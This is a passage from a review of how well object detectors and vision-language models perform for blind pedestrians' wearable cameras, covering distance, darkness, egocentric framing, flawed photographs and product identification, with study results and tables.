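For YOLO11x and GPT-4o-mini, the combined loss is about equal to the sum of the separate losses. For the other two, it is larger by 6 and 10 points. Distance also reduces recall proportionally more at night. Between 5.4 and 23 m, YOLO11x keeps 56% of its recall by day but about 35% at night. This fits the prediction from optics that noise reduces detection of small objects more. The estimates are rough because the classifier agreed with the human labels only about 90% of the time.

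Night vision helped GPT-4o-mini a lot at 23 m, barely helped YOLO11x and made Qwen slightly worse, so a device maker would have to test night vision with the model the device uses.

### Small details and the newest models

The VLMs in *SynDORBench* are already old. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They controlled the size of details in pixels instead of the distance, but the formula for pixels on target converts between the two.

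In one test, the models had to read random five-character codes printed in black on a white label. On small images, every model could read half of the codes once the capital letters were between 4 and 6 pixels tall. For a 1080p camera with a 90-degree view, a letter 10 cm tall is 5 pixels tall in the image at about 19 m. That distance is a best case because it assumes perfect print and no blur. Feng and colleagues' older text reader could read real signs from only 4 m away.

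Large photographs gave worse results because Claude and Gemini shrink them before the model processes them. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet needed letters 12 pixels tall. A 1080p frame from a pair of glasses is small enough that Claude would not shrink it, so the camera would limit the results instead.

Small objects remained harder for Claude even in full-size photographs. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small details in real photographs. For the photographs that Claude received at full size, also sending enlarged sections raised accuracy by 12 points for Haiku 5.5, the smaller model, and by 5 for Sonnet. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, say VLMs miss such objects because the object covers too few of the units into which the model divides an image, and because the model has to search too much at once.

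The models differed most in how they failed. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with the enlarged sections but not with the whole photograph. In about half of these cases, both Claude and Gemini answered that they couldn't tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of them and Claude in 5% to 9%. Someone who asks for the number of an approaching bus and gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to walk closer or wait, as they would have after "I can't tell".

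### What the 30-pixel threshold measures

The 30-pixel threshold in Chauhan and colleagues' robot study comes from 64,000 detections that the open-vocabulary detector GroundingDINO made in a simulator. A second model, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, classified each detection as real or false. It did no better than chance on detections smaller than 20 pixels but was reliable by 30. The threshold therefore indicates the size at which a detection can be trusted. It doesn't account for missed objects, so it would stay the same even if a detector missed most 30-pixel people.

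Chauhan and colleagues use a separate rule for misses, which sets the chance of detecting a target that is present at 60% up to 15 m, 30% at 30 m and 9% beyond about 40 m. When a robot sees nobody, it uses these numbers to update the odds that someone is there, multiplying them by 0.4 at 10 m and by 0.9 at 40 m. For a wearable, the percentages would have to come from real images.

Their simulation also suggests that a device should report distances more cautiously than directions. For detections beyond 10 m, the estimated position was typically wrong by 10 to 18 m, but the line of sight passed within 1 or 2 m of the object.

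### Recall against size at a crosswalk

*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a system that monitors a crosswalk through a fisheye camera on a pole and warns pedestrians about approaching cyclists. Turkcan trained YOLO11x on COCO photographs distorted to look like fisheye images, then plotted its recall against the area of each object's bounding box. Across all sizes, recall was 0.755 for people and 0.747 for bicycles and motorcycles.

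For each simulated cyclist, the software then calculates how large the box would be in the camera's image, looks up the recall for that size on the curve and randomly drops the cyclist from the share of frames in which the detector would miss it. With this camera, a pedestrian's box shrinks below 32 × 32 pixels, the size under which COCO classes an object as small, at roughly 11 m.

This is an easy way to estimate recall at distances that nobody has filmed, but it assumes that recall depends only on size. It also seems to treat each frame as independent. At a recall of 0.5, the chance of missing a cyclist in ten frames in a row, or a third of a second, would then be about one in a thousand. A real detector that misses a cyclist in dark clothes will probably miss them in the next frame too, so the simulation likely overstates how reliable the warnings are. Turkcan didn't model rain or low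 light, and lists them as reasons not to run the system unsupervised yet.

### A detector that failed up close

For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) used a drone to film a person walking along a trail from four heights. They trained the small detector YOLO11n on HERIDAL, the collection of high-altitude rescue photographs, and compared it with the standard version trained on COCO. The scores measure how often the walker was among a detector's 16 most confident detections, which is lenient because it allows 15 false alarms per frame.

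| Height | Samples | Aerial model, full-size tiles | Aerial model, frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels | Aerial model, frame shrunk to 640 pixels | COCO model, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m | 109 | 91.7% | 89.0% | 1.8% | 15.6% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 50.0% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 3.8% | 17.3% | 69.2% | 88.5% |

In the tiled version, the detector searched 24 overlapping pieces of the frame at full resolution. It found the walker in 91.7% of samples at 117.5 m but only 3.8% at 9.3 m. The COCO model found the walker more often at the shorter distance.

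The bottom row shows why. The footage and the aerial model are the same in its first three scores, and only the size of the image changes. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels makes the walker six times smaller and raises the score from 3.8% to 69.2%. The aerial model had learned what people look like when they are tiny, and at full size this one was too big for it. (Some tiles may also have cut the walker in two.)

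Size can't explain all the scores in the table, though. The walker at 117.5 m in the 1,280-pixel frame is almost exactly as large as at 60.3 m in the 640-pixel frame, yet the scores are 89% and 23%. Something else must have differed between the clips, perhaps the background or the light.

Venkat and Anjali also warn that they can't tell what caused the misses in a second set of clips, in which a person kept still, because height, clothing, pose, occlusion, resolution and training data all changed together. Clothing probably had a large effect. At 60 m and above, the person was among YOLO11n's top 16 results in at most 7.5% of samples when wearing earth tones, but in up to 100% at 90 m when wearing a bright vest. All the footage comes from one site on two afternoons.

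Wearable devices will not be used 117 m above the ground, but Yuan and colleagues' detector also got worse at close range when the frames were larger than its training images. A maker who retrains a detector to work at longer distances should therefore test it again on people 1 to 3 m away.

### How to score by distance

The accuracy of a curve of recall against distance depends on how accurately the distances were measured. Feng and colleagues measured theirs on the ground from the middle of one end of each site, so an individual cone could be nearer or farther than its label. Distances estimated from the image can be much less accurate. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, estimated the distance to a partly hidden pedestrian in two ways. The height of the bounding box gave 20.8 m, while a model that estimates depth from a single image gave 13.6 m, because it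 measured the distance to whatever was in front of the person. With 10 m bands, the two estimates would put this pedestrian in different bands.

The width of the distance bands matters most at close range. A person's height in pixels halves between 5 and 10 m, but falls by only an eighth between 35 and 40 m. Bands whose far limit is twice their near limit, such as 5–10, 10–20 and 20–40 m, each cover the same twofold range of sizes. Studies of vehicles often use wider bands. *EviScope* (2026), a study of long-range 3D detection, starts with a band from 0 to 25 m, which would hide nearly all the differences that matter to a pedestrian.

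Occlusion, where something blocks part of the view of a person, also increases with distance. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector on the KITTI driving images, which have measured distances. Among the pedestrians it found, the share not labelled fully visible was 24% between 5 and 10 m, 41% between 10 and 20 m and 48% beyond 20 m. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones, so recall would fall with distance even if everyone stayed the same size in the image. Tests can account for this by reporting results for fully visible people separately in each distance band.

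Recall estimates are also less precise when a distance band contains few objects. If the true recall is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 10 people, 14 with 30, 8 with 100 and 4 with 400. *EviScope* prints the number of objects beside each score and leaves out groups of fewer than 30, and other tests would benefit from doing the same. Each object must also be counted only once. Onyenweaku and colleagues report 26 detections of heavily hidden pedestrians in their nearest band, but they also report that these come from only 10 people, because three copies of the detector each contributed detections.

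False alarms are harder to sort into distance bands, since a box drawn where there is no object has no true distance. A detection range also depends on precision, which changes from place to place. When Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's confidence threshold at one location and used it at others, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had aimed for. Recall may also change between places. A detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues trained on KITTI's images of German roads scored an mAP of 0.88 on KITTI and 0.45 on street scenes in Lagos. Another, trained on the more varied CityPersons collection, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images.

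## Recordings from worn cameras and from a pedestrian's viewpoint

In most of the tests at known distances, the camera was stationary or somebody aimed it at the subject. A worn camera moves when the wearer turns towards a sound or tilts their head, and its lighting changes when they walk from sunlight into a dark hallway.

### What falls outside the picture

The camera on a pair of glasses is about 1.6 m above the ground. If it records a widescreen image with a horizontal view of 64 degrees and the wearer's head is level, the bottom edge of the image meets the ground about 4.6 m ahead. A step or manhole closer than that is out of the picture, so the device has to detect it earlier, when it looks smaller, and keep track of it as the wearer approaches. A phone worn upright on the chest, with the same view along its long side, captures the ground from about 2 m ahead. Zandi and colleagues point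 out that a manhole is mere texture in an image from a car but fills much of the frame for a pedestrian one metre away, although the pedestrian's camera would have to point down for this to happen.

People can also leave the camera's view at the sides. With a 64-degree view, someone standing 1 m to the side of the wearer's path goes out of view when they are 1.6 m ahead, or 4.7 m ahead if the wearer's head is turned 20 degrees the other way. With a 110-degree view, these distances fall to 0.7 m and 1.4 m, but the person covers fewer pixels.

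The light can change suddenly at a doorway, and automatic exposure takes a moment to adjust, so the first frames afterwards can be almost black or almost white. Turning to go through the door also blurs the image, which should affect distant objects most, according to the motion-blur formula.

### The same scene from two cameras

Videos from worn cameras usually show different things from other videos, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the viewpoint. *Is Tracking really more challenging in First Person Egocentric Vision?* (Dunnhofer, Manigrasso and Micheloni, 2025) solved this with 544 pairs of videos. In each pair, a worn camera and an outside camera simultaneously recorded the same activity, such as cooking or repairing something.

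The trackers tested receive an object's position in the first frame and have to follow it through the rest of the video. Trackers that return boxes scored on average 9.5 points lower out of 100 on the wearer's video. Much of the loss came from objects that left the view and returned. In short clips where the object stayed visible, the gap was smaller for most trackers, and trackers based on SAM 2, a large model for outlining objects, did slightly better on the wearer's video.

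Camera motion, blur and similar-looking objects nearby also caused more problems in the wearer's video, as did the distortion a wide lens produces at the edges of the image. However, objects in the wearer's hands were easier to follow in the wearer's video, probably because they look bigger there.

The choice of training videos made a large difference. These are the scores of one tracker, STARK, over whole activities:

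| Training videos | Score, wearer's video | Score, outside video |
|---|---|---|
| General collections | 35.5 | 42.8 |
| Outside cameras | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Worn cameras | 49.8 | 38.4 |
| Both | 47.9 | 50.0 |

When trained on matching video, STARK did about as well on the wearer's video as on the outside one. The wearer's viewpoint is therefore hard largely because models have seldom been trained on it. This probably applies to detectors too, although a detector processes each frame separately and so can't lose track of an object. Warning systems that follow boxes from frame to frame, as Hammady and Kumari's does, would have difficulty with both detection and tracking.

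### Faces in a blind person's videos

In an early test from 2016, De Marco, Fenu and colleagues (*Computer Vision for the Blind*, 2017) ran six face detectors on four videos that a blind person had recorded at a library, a coffee shop, an office and a bus stop. The person used camera glasses for two of the videos and a camera on a short necklace for the other two. The researchers drew boxes around 3,699 faces in 1,728 frames.

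All six face detectors did badly. The best single result came from NPD at the bus stop, where it found 75% of the faces, but 31% of its boxes were wrong. In the library, it found 22% of the faces. The Viola-Jones detector had the highest average recall, 0.51, but drew about seven false boxes per frame. A detector based on deep learning found almost no faces. De Marco and colleagues kept every detector's default settings, so some of these differences only reflect how readily each detector marked something as a face at those settings.

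They also examined which faces the detectors missed. They list a recall for each kind of face, but the two figures in each pair add up almost exactly to the detector's overall recall. The figures therefore seem to be shares of all faces. Dividing them by how common each kind of face was gives the actual recall, averaged over the four videos:

| Kind of face | Share of faces | Recall, NPD | Recall, Viola-Jones |
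|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted less than 15° | 86% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Tilted more | 14% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Both eyes visible | 77% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Turned to the side | 23% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Unobstructed | 91% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Partly hidden | 9% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Over 1% of the image | 24% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Smaller | 76% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Near the centre | 29% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Farther out | 71% | 0.48 | 0.51 |

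De Marco and colleagues were surprised that every detector did better on faces far from the centre, where the lens distorts most. After the correction, the difference is small for NPD and absent for Viola-Jones.

Tilt mattered most, and a face can be tilted in the image because the wearer's head is tilted, even if the other person is standing straight. In the two videos from the glasses, 14% and 33% of faces were tilted by more than 15 degrees, compared with 5% and 3% in the two from the necklace. This is weak evidence because the videos were also filmed in different places, but it fits the expectation that a camera on the chest moves less than one on the head. The detectors are long out of date, but the tilt comes from how people wear cameras, so it would affect a new device too.

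### Ten blind people in a corridor

*Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a working device with ten blind people. Each wore Vuzix Blade glasses and walked eight times along a corridor 20 m long and 2 m wide, while a sighted person walked towards them. Forty of the passersby were strangers who didn't know they would meet a blind person, and the rest were members of the research lab. The blind participants had to ask each passerby for the number of a nearby office.

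The glasses sent one photo a second to a server, which searched each photo for a face. If the server found one, a voice announced that a person was there, which side they were on, how far away they were, and whether they were looking at the wearer. Lee and colleagues later labelled 3,175 frames by hand to find out what the camera had captured.

The passerby's head was in 98% of frames when they were more than 2 m away, but in only 56% when they were closer. Some part of their body was visible in 66% of the close frames, so a detector that also recognized torsos and arms could have found the passerby in slightly more of them.

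The close-range results varied widely between participants. The other person's head was in 92% of close frames for one participant, who had some remaining sight, and in 10% for another, who walked fast. Many participants moved their heads from side to side, especially while talking. During conversations, the camera of one man blind from birth captured no part of the other person in 89% of frames. The corridor's fixed camera showed him standing next to them but not facing them. A wider lens would help, but a person standing at the wearer's shoulder can be outside even a 110-degree view.

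The low frame rate made things worse. Two people walking toward each other at 1.2 m/s each close the last 2 m between them in less than a second, so the glasses might take only one photo in that time. Lee and colleagues suggest taking photos more often when someone is near.

Even when a passerby was in the picture, the system usually missed them. Recall was 0.33 for frames that showed any part of the person and 0.34 for frames that showed the head. Both figures exclude frames with nobody in them, so the framing failures are in addition to these misses.

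In 80% of the misses, the passerby was more than 5 m away and their face was too small to detect. A face is about a ninth as tall as a standing person, so a face detector has roughly a ninth of the range of a person detector that needs the same number of pixels. The system wasn't reliable at short range either. Even if it made all its detections within 5 m, the other 20% of misses would limit its recall there to about 0.7.

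Precision was 1.0, but this means little because the system had hardly any opportunity to raise a false alarm. There was always a passerby, and nothing on the walls looked like a face.

When the system detected someone, it usually reported the correct side, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. Its distance estimates were much less accurate, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.66, even though for half of the walks it had to report only "near" or "far", with the boundary at 5 m. It calculated distance from the height of the face in the image, using 240 photos of six people. Lee and colleagues suspect that the photos were too few and too similar, and note that the estimates also depend on the wearer's height and the camera's angle.

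The researchers didn't sort the misses by blur or light, and an indoor corridor has fairly constant light. The study is good evidence about framing and distance, but it can't show how many more misses blur or darkness would cause.

Seven of the ten participants said they had no sure way to check the system's announcements. Six waited for several announcements before relying on any. They trusted the system more when it recognized lab members by name, because they could compare the name with the person's voice.

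### Walking at night

For *HRBUST-LLPED* (2023), Li, Sun and colleagues walked around a university campus on winter and summer evenings, filming pedestrians with a low-light camera attached to a helmet. They filmed mostly in what they call starlight-level illumination. From 150 videos, they selected 4,269 frames containing 32,148 pedestrians, or about 7.5 per frame.

They trained small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on five-sixths of these frames and tested them on the rest. YOLOv8s reached an average precision (AP) of 63.6 by the strict measure. Training it first on other collections of pedestrian photographs raised this by about six points, whichever collection they used:

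| Earlier pedestrian training | Images | Time of day | Strict AP on the dark test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.6 |
| KITTI | 1,796 | Day | 69.7 |
| LLVIP | 12,025 | Night | 69.5 |
| TJU-PED | 53,585 | Day and night | 69.9 |

Night photographs helped no more than daytime ones, and using thirty times as many images added almost nothing. The models with earlier training also trained for twice as many rounds in total, which may account for some of the gain. Li and colleagues didn't test any detector on the dark frames before it had trained on them, so we don't know how much the dark training images themselves helped.

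With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the best version of YOLOv8s missed 7% of the pedestrians, and 9% of its boxes were false. This is far better than the near-zero recall that Vinaykumar and Kamasani found in simulated dusk. The camera is probably the main reason for the difference. Its pixels are 8 micrometres wide, so each has about 64 times the area of a 1-micrometre phone pixel and collects far more light.

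The test was also easier than a real walk. Li and colleagues replaced blurred frames with sharp ones from up to seven frames earlier or later, but a device has to process the blurred frames too. They also left out frames without pedestrians, where a device can raise false alarms. The test frames came from the same videos as the training frames, only three seconds away from the nearest one, so many of the same people appear in both. Li and colleagues also reduced the noise in each frame by combining it with its neighbours, but a device could do the same.

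The lens also gives an unusually narrow view, only about 13 degrees wide, because a focal length of 25 mm with 8-micrometre pixels is equivalent to 3,125 pixels. Most pedestrians in the collection take up 10% to 40% of the image height, which would put an adult between 23 and 92 m away. If the published specifications are right, the scores measure detection of distant people through a telephoto lens and are almost no guide to detection of someone 3 m away.

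A more recent collection has the opposite strengths, with ordinary cameras, close objects and a lot of movement. Yoon, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EgoXtreme*, recorded 15 people wearing Meta's Aria research glasses for almost 13 hours. They tested pose estimation, in which a model works out an object's exact position and orientation. The models received the correct box for each object, so the scores leave out any errors in detection. The table shows how often a model called PicoPose was accurate to within 30% of the object's diameter, in scenes without smoke:

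| Activity | Average speed of the glasses | Normal light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated work with tools | 0.03 m/s | 76.8% | 64.1% |
| Searching for emergency equipment | 0.47 m/s | 67.8% | 36.2% |
| Swinging bats, clubs and rackets | 0.40 m/s | 24.6% | 17.9% |

Poor light almost halved the score for people walking around looking for a first-aid kit or fire extinguisher. It lowered the score less for seated work, where some of the "poor" light came from a headlamp or torch. The sports scores were low even in good light, because the objects moved fast and the frame often cut them off. Smoke affected the search scores less than light did. It lowered the score by about five points in poor light, but in normal light the score was five points higher with smoke than without.

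The activities used different objects, so the table can't separate the effects of movement and light. *DarkDriving* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison for cars. It provides 9,538 pairs of labelled images from a closed test track, with one image in each pair taken by day and the other by night, from positions that match to within centimetres. A person walking could hardly repeat their head movements that precisely. A camera on a fixed stand at head height could take matching pairs, but its images would lack the blur and sway of a worn camera.

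### Collections of pavement obstacles

Several research groups have photographed the things that pedestrians bump into or trip over. The figures for WOTR and VIDVIP come from Zandi and colleagues' review.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Labelled objects per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOTR | 13,928 | 20 | 13.6 |
| VIDVIP | 32,036 | 39 | 16.8 |
| PEDESTRIAN | 82,120 | 29 | One obstacle type per video |
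| ROD | 24,326 | 25 | 1.7 |

For *PEDESTRIAN* (2025), Thoma, Theodosiou and colleagues used phones held at chest height to film obstacles such as potholes, bins and parked motorcycles in Nicosia. They recorded 340 short videos, about a third each in sunshine, under cloud and at night. Each of the 16 models they trained correctly identified the type of obstacle in more than 99% of test images.

This is a score for classification, so the models didn't have to find the obstacle or draw a box. The test images were also nearly copies of the training images, because Thoma and colleagues took 14,500 frames from 39 minutes of video, about six per second, and divided them at random. A typical test frame is a fraction of a second away from a training frame in the same video, so a model can succeed by recognizing the wall behind the bin. Thoma and colleagues didn't report results separately for day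 and night, although their videos would allow it. If they kept whole videos or streets out of the training set, the same recordings could provide a useful test of night-time performance.

ROD is a more demanding test because its models have to detect the obstacles. Zandi and colleagues combined 29 public collections with their own photographs from Tehran and Toronto. The six small YOLO models they trained had recalls between 0.867 and 0.889 on 1,629 test images. Obstacle Finder, a comparable public collection with 15 classes, has a reported recall of 0.584 on its own test images, but the difference could be due to the images as much as the models.

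The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so the models have already learned how those photographers framed a bench or a staircase. Zandi and colleagues chose two contrasting cities to help models work in new places, but they didn't keep either city out of the training data to test this. They could trace only 6.5% of the images to their own photography, though they may have taken more.

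Their method of selecting new photographs may also make the test easier. Before adding a set of photographs of one kind of object, they trained a small detector on that set. If precision, recall or mAP was below 0.90, they took more photographs. This check keeps out bad labels, but it could also keep out the blurred, dark or cluttered views that a worn camera produces.

The test images have only 1.5 labelled objects on average, and Pathak and colleagues found that detectors are most robust on images with a single object. Zandi and colleagues say they label nearby hazards and leave out the distant background. That suits a warning device, but the recall figure then gives little indication of how early a device would detect something. They also don't break the results down by distance, blur or light. The New York backpack videos, which show streets the detector had never trained on, are a better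 guide to recall in real use.

ROD is still useful for comparing small models, as long as the comparison uses recall. YOLO12n ranks first by recall but third by mAP, and YOLO26n ranks third by recall but fifth by mAP. The models differ more in how many people they find than in average recall. YOLO12n found 86% of the 320 people in the test images and YOLOv10n found 76%, a difference of about 33 people. YOLO12n was the slowest of the six models, taking 16.7 ms per image on a server card, compared with 12.5 ms for the fastest.

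## Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people who take photographs with a phone choose the subject and the moment, whereas a worn camera records whatever the wearer faces. But they can't check the result on the screen, so their photographs contain real flaws, often several at once. This makes the photographs a useful check on tests that add one artificial flaw at a time.

Most of the research uses VizWiz, a public collection of photographs and questions from a phone app released in May 2011. A user took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it, such as what kind of soup a can contained, and typically waited nearly two minutes for a person elsewhere to answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people used the app, which gathered 72,205 questions in four years. Users agreed to share about two-thirds of the questions anonymously, and more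 than 31,000 of these went into the collection.

Before publishing VizWiz, the researchers removed every picture in which they noticed part of a face, a prescription or an address. They also removed 578 poor-quality pictures because enhancing them might have revealed private details. The dataset is therefore of little use for testing how well a model detects people, the class that matters most in the street studies.

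### How often each flaw occurs

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, showed each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs to five paid online workers. Each worker either described the photograph in a sentence or reported that its quality was too poor to recognize the content, then ticked any flaws on a list. "Framing" meant that parts of necessary items were missing, "rotation" meant that the photograph needed turning, and "obstruction" meant that a finger or another object was in the way. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

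| Label | Share of photographs | Share of those that were unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 4% |

(The 19% and 26% follow from other figures in the study. For example, 71.0% of the unrecognizable photographs were blurred, and 71.0 × 14.8 ÷ 41.0 gives 26.)

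Of the photographs, 14.8% were unrecognizable. Bad lighting was rare, but photographs with bad lighting were unrecognizable far more often than those with blur or bad framing. Rotation did little harm because a person can tilt their head or turn the picture.

Chiu and colleagues report that 51.6% of photographs have a flaw, but this is the share without a "no flaws" label. The share of VizWiz photographs with at least one flaw label must be at least 55.6%, which is the share labelled as badly framed. The figures differ because a label needs only two votes, so a photograph can be labelled both "framing" and "no flaws". In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) used 7,147 photographs with these labels and counted 3,949 as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 must be both. People evidently disagree about what counts as a flaw.

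The labels also apply to the whole picture, as Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures*. A photograph labelled "blurred" may show a sharp can in front of a blurred kitchen, or the reverse.

Crowdworkers judged 28.7% of the questions unanswerable from the photograph, but only 30% of those photographs were unrecognizable. A sharper camera wouldn't have helped with the rest, because people could tell what they were looking at but the picture didn't contain the answer. The expiry date, for example, might have been on the other side of the packet.

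Chiu and colleagues also tried five existing programs that rate image quality, but none could separate the recognizable photographs from the unrecognizable ones. The researchers suspect this is partly because such programs often learn from artificial blur, noise and compression, which differ from the flaws that a badly focused or badly aimed camera produces. The flaws in COCO-C are also artificial, which is a reason for caution about its robustness scores.

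### What users say about their own photographs

In March 2025, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI tools to describe images, for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. More than 80% had a university degree, so the respondents may be more practised with such tools than most blind people. Three-quarters used AI at least once a week to identify products such as food, toiletries and cleaning supplies. The phone apps Be My AI and Seeing AI were the most popular, but 25 respondents used Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

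Two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Most needed two or three photographs per product, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. They rated how much each problem affects the description, and how well their tool helps them notice it, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent):

| Problem | Effect on the description | Help in noticing it |
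|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance to the object | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Position of the hand | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

Distance ranks almost as high as blur, but respondents got much less help with it. Only six people were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough.

The most common error was a description that was correct but lacked a detail the person needed, such as "beans" without the kind. Partly correct descriptions can be more dangerous. One respondent's tool identified a can of pears as peaches, and the respondent's husband is severely allergic to peaches. Another respondent had been given the wrong names for medicines.

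Many respondents took the risk into account: 69% would mostly or always use only AI to read a food label, but 37% would do so to check for allergens. Still, more than 45% would rely on it for a medicine label. Over half said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. The survey probably understates how often errors occur, because people can report only the errors they notice.

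### Four models and 1,859 products

Garg and colleagues then gave product photographs from VizWiz to two commercial VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, and to two with downloadable weights, Molmo 72B and Llama 3.2 90B. They took the photographs and quality labels from Chiu and colleagues' study and from *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which provides five human captions for each picture.

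The researchers classed a photograph as good if at least four of the five crowdworkers had found no flaws in it, and as flawed if at least four had agreed on a particular flaw. They left out photographs that met neither criterion, as well as those showing more than one product.

Four researchers then tried to identify each product, sometimes by searching online, and wrote down its type, brand and variety. They removed any photograph whose product they couldn't identify with confidence. This left 1,130 of the 1,696 flawed candidate photographs, along with 729 good ones.

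The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right type, brand and variety and added no serious error. They accepted "soft drink" for soda but not "fried chicken" for grilled chicken. They checked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written them, because automatic scoring can give a high score to a caption that names the wrong product in similar words, such as "Diet Coke" for "Coke Zero".

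| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
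| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 98.5% on good photographs to 74.9% on flawed ones, while its error rate rose about seventeenfold, from 1.5% (11 of 729) to 25.1% (284 of 1,130). The error rate matters more to the user. Because GPT-4.1 made only 11 errors on the good photographs, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 30. Llama's accuracy fell by more percentage points, but its error rate only quadrupled, because it was already wrong on 14% of the good photographs. Someone who has learned to trust GPT-4.1 on good photographs may therefore be less prepared for its errors on flawed ones.

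The errors are often specific and plausible. One photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero cut off the brand name, and GPT-4.1 identified the drink as Dr Pepper while the other three models identified it as Pepsi. Gemini identified a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as sliced strawberries in syrup. Garg and colleagues' slides for the study include a box of devil's food cake mix that GPT-4.1 described as frozen lasagna and Gemini described as cat food.

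Small changes in where the camera points can affect whether a model identifies an object. All four models failed to identify a box of the medicine Mucinex when it was blurred and rotated and half of the "M" was outside the picture. Three of them identified it in a second photograph, where the box was still blurred and rotated but the whole "M" was visible.

Each model was instructed not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible, which probably made such errors harder to spot. Be My AI, by contrast, sometimes suggests taking another picture. The test is therefore good evidence of how often a model can name a product, but not of how often a commercial app would warn the user that it can't.

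All four models are old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. Vohra and Xu tested newer models on small details and clean print, but not on blur or labels cut off by the edge of the picture. Newer models would probably also score higher on the VizWiz products, but when the brand name is outside the frame, any model has to infer it from the colours and whatever else is visible.

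### Why a second flaw can cost less than the first

Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each flaw separately changed the odds of a correct caption (the number of correct captions for every wrong one). Across the four models, blur cut the odds by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%.

Odds are the number of correct captions for every wrong one, so an 88.3% cut in the odds can be a much smaller cut in the share of correct captions. For GPT-4.1 on a photograph with no flaws, the regression estimates odds of about 38 to 1, or 97% correct. Cutting those odds by 88.3% leaves about 4.5 to 1, or 82% correct.

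The regression also includes terms for combinations of flaws. Bad framing cut the odds by 84.5% if the photograph was otherwise good, but by only about 49% if it was also blurred. GPT-4.1 identified 71% of the products in photographs with both flaws, but would have identified only about 24% if each flaw had reduced the odds as much as it did alone.

Garg and colleagues conclude that once a photograph is bad enough for a model to struggle, more damage makes less difference. That may be part of the explanation, but the choice of photographs probably contributes too. A product that is badly blurred and half out of the picture is hard for anyone to identify, so the researchers probably removed such photographs. The photographs with two flaws that remained may therefore have had milder flaws than those with one. This can't be checked from the yes-or-no labels, which don't distinguish slight blur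 from severe blur.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of flaws. GPT-4.1 failed on 22% of the photographs that were only blurred, 11% of those that were only rotated, and 43% of those that were both, which is more than the first two rates added together. Only 75 photographs were both blurred and rotated, so the margin of error is about 11 points and the excess may be partly chance. Designers would still be unwise to assume that extra flaws add few failures, especially as 59% of the flawed photographs had more than one.

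In separate analyses of each model, the most harmful image problem was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini and rotation for Molmo. A company that changes the model its glasses use could therefore change which photographs the glasses get wrong, even if the average score stays the same.

Survey respondents complained about cans and bottles, but rounded labels made no significant difference to the models. This is probably because the test covered only details that a person could find in the picture. Someone holding a can has to keep turning it because the text they need is on the other side.

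### Lighting, and objects that models seldom see

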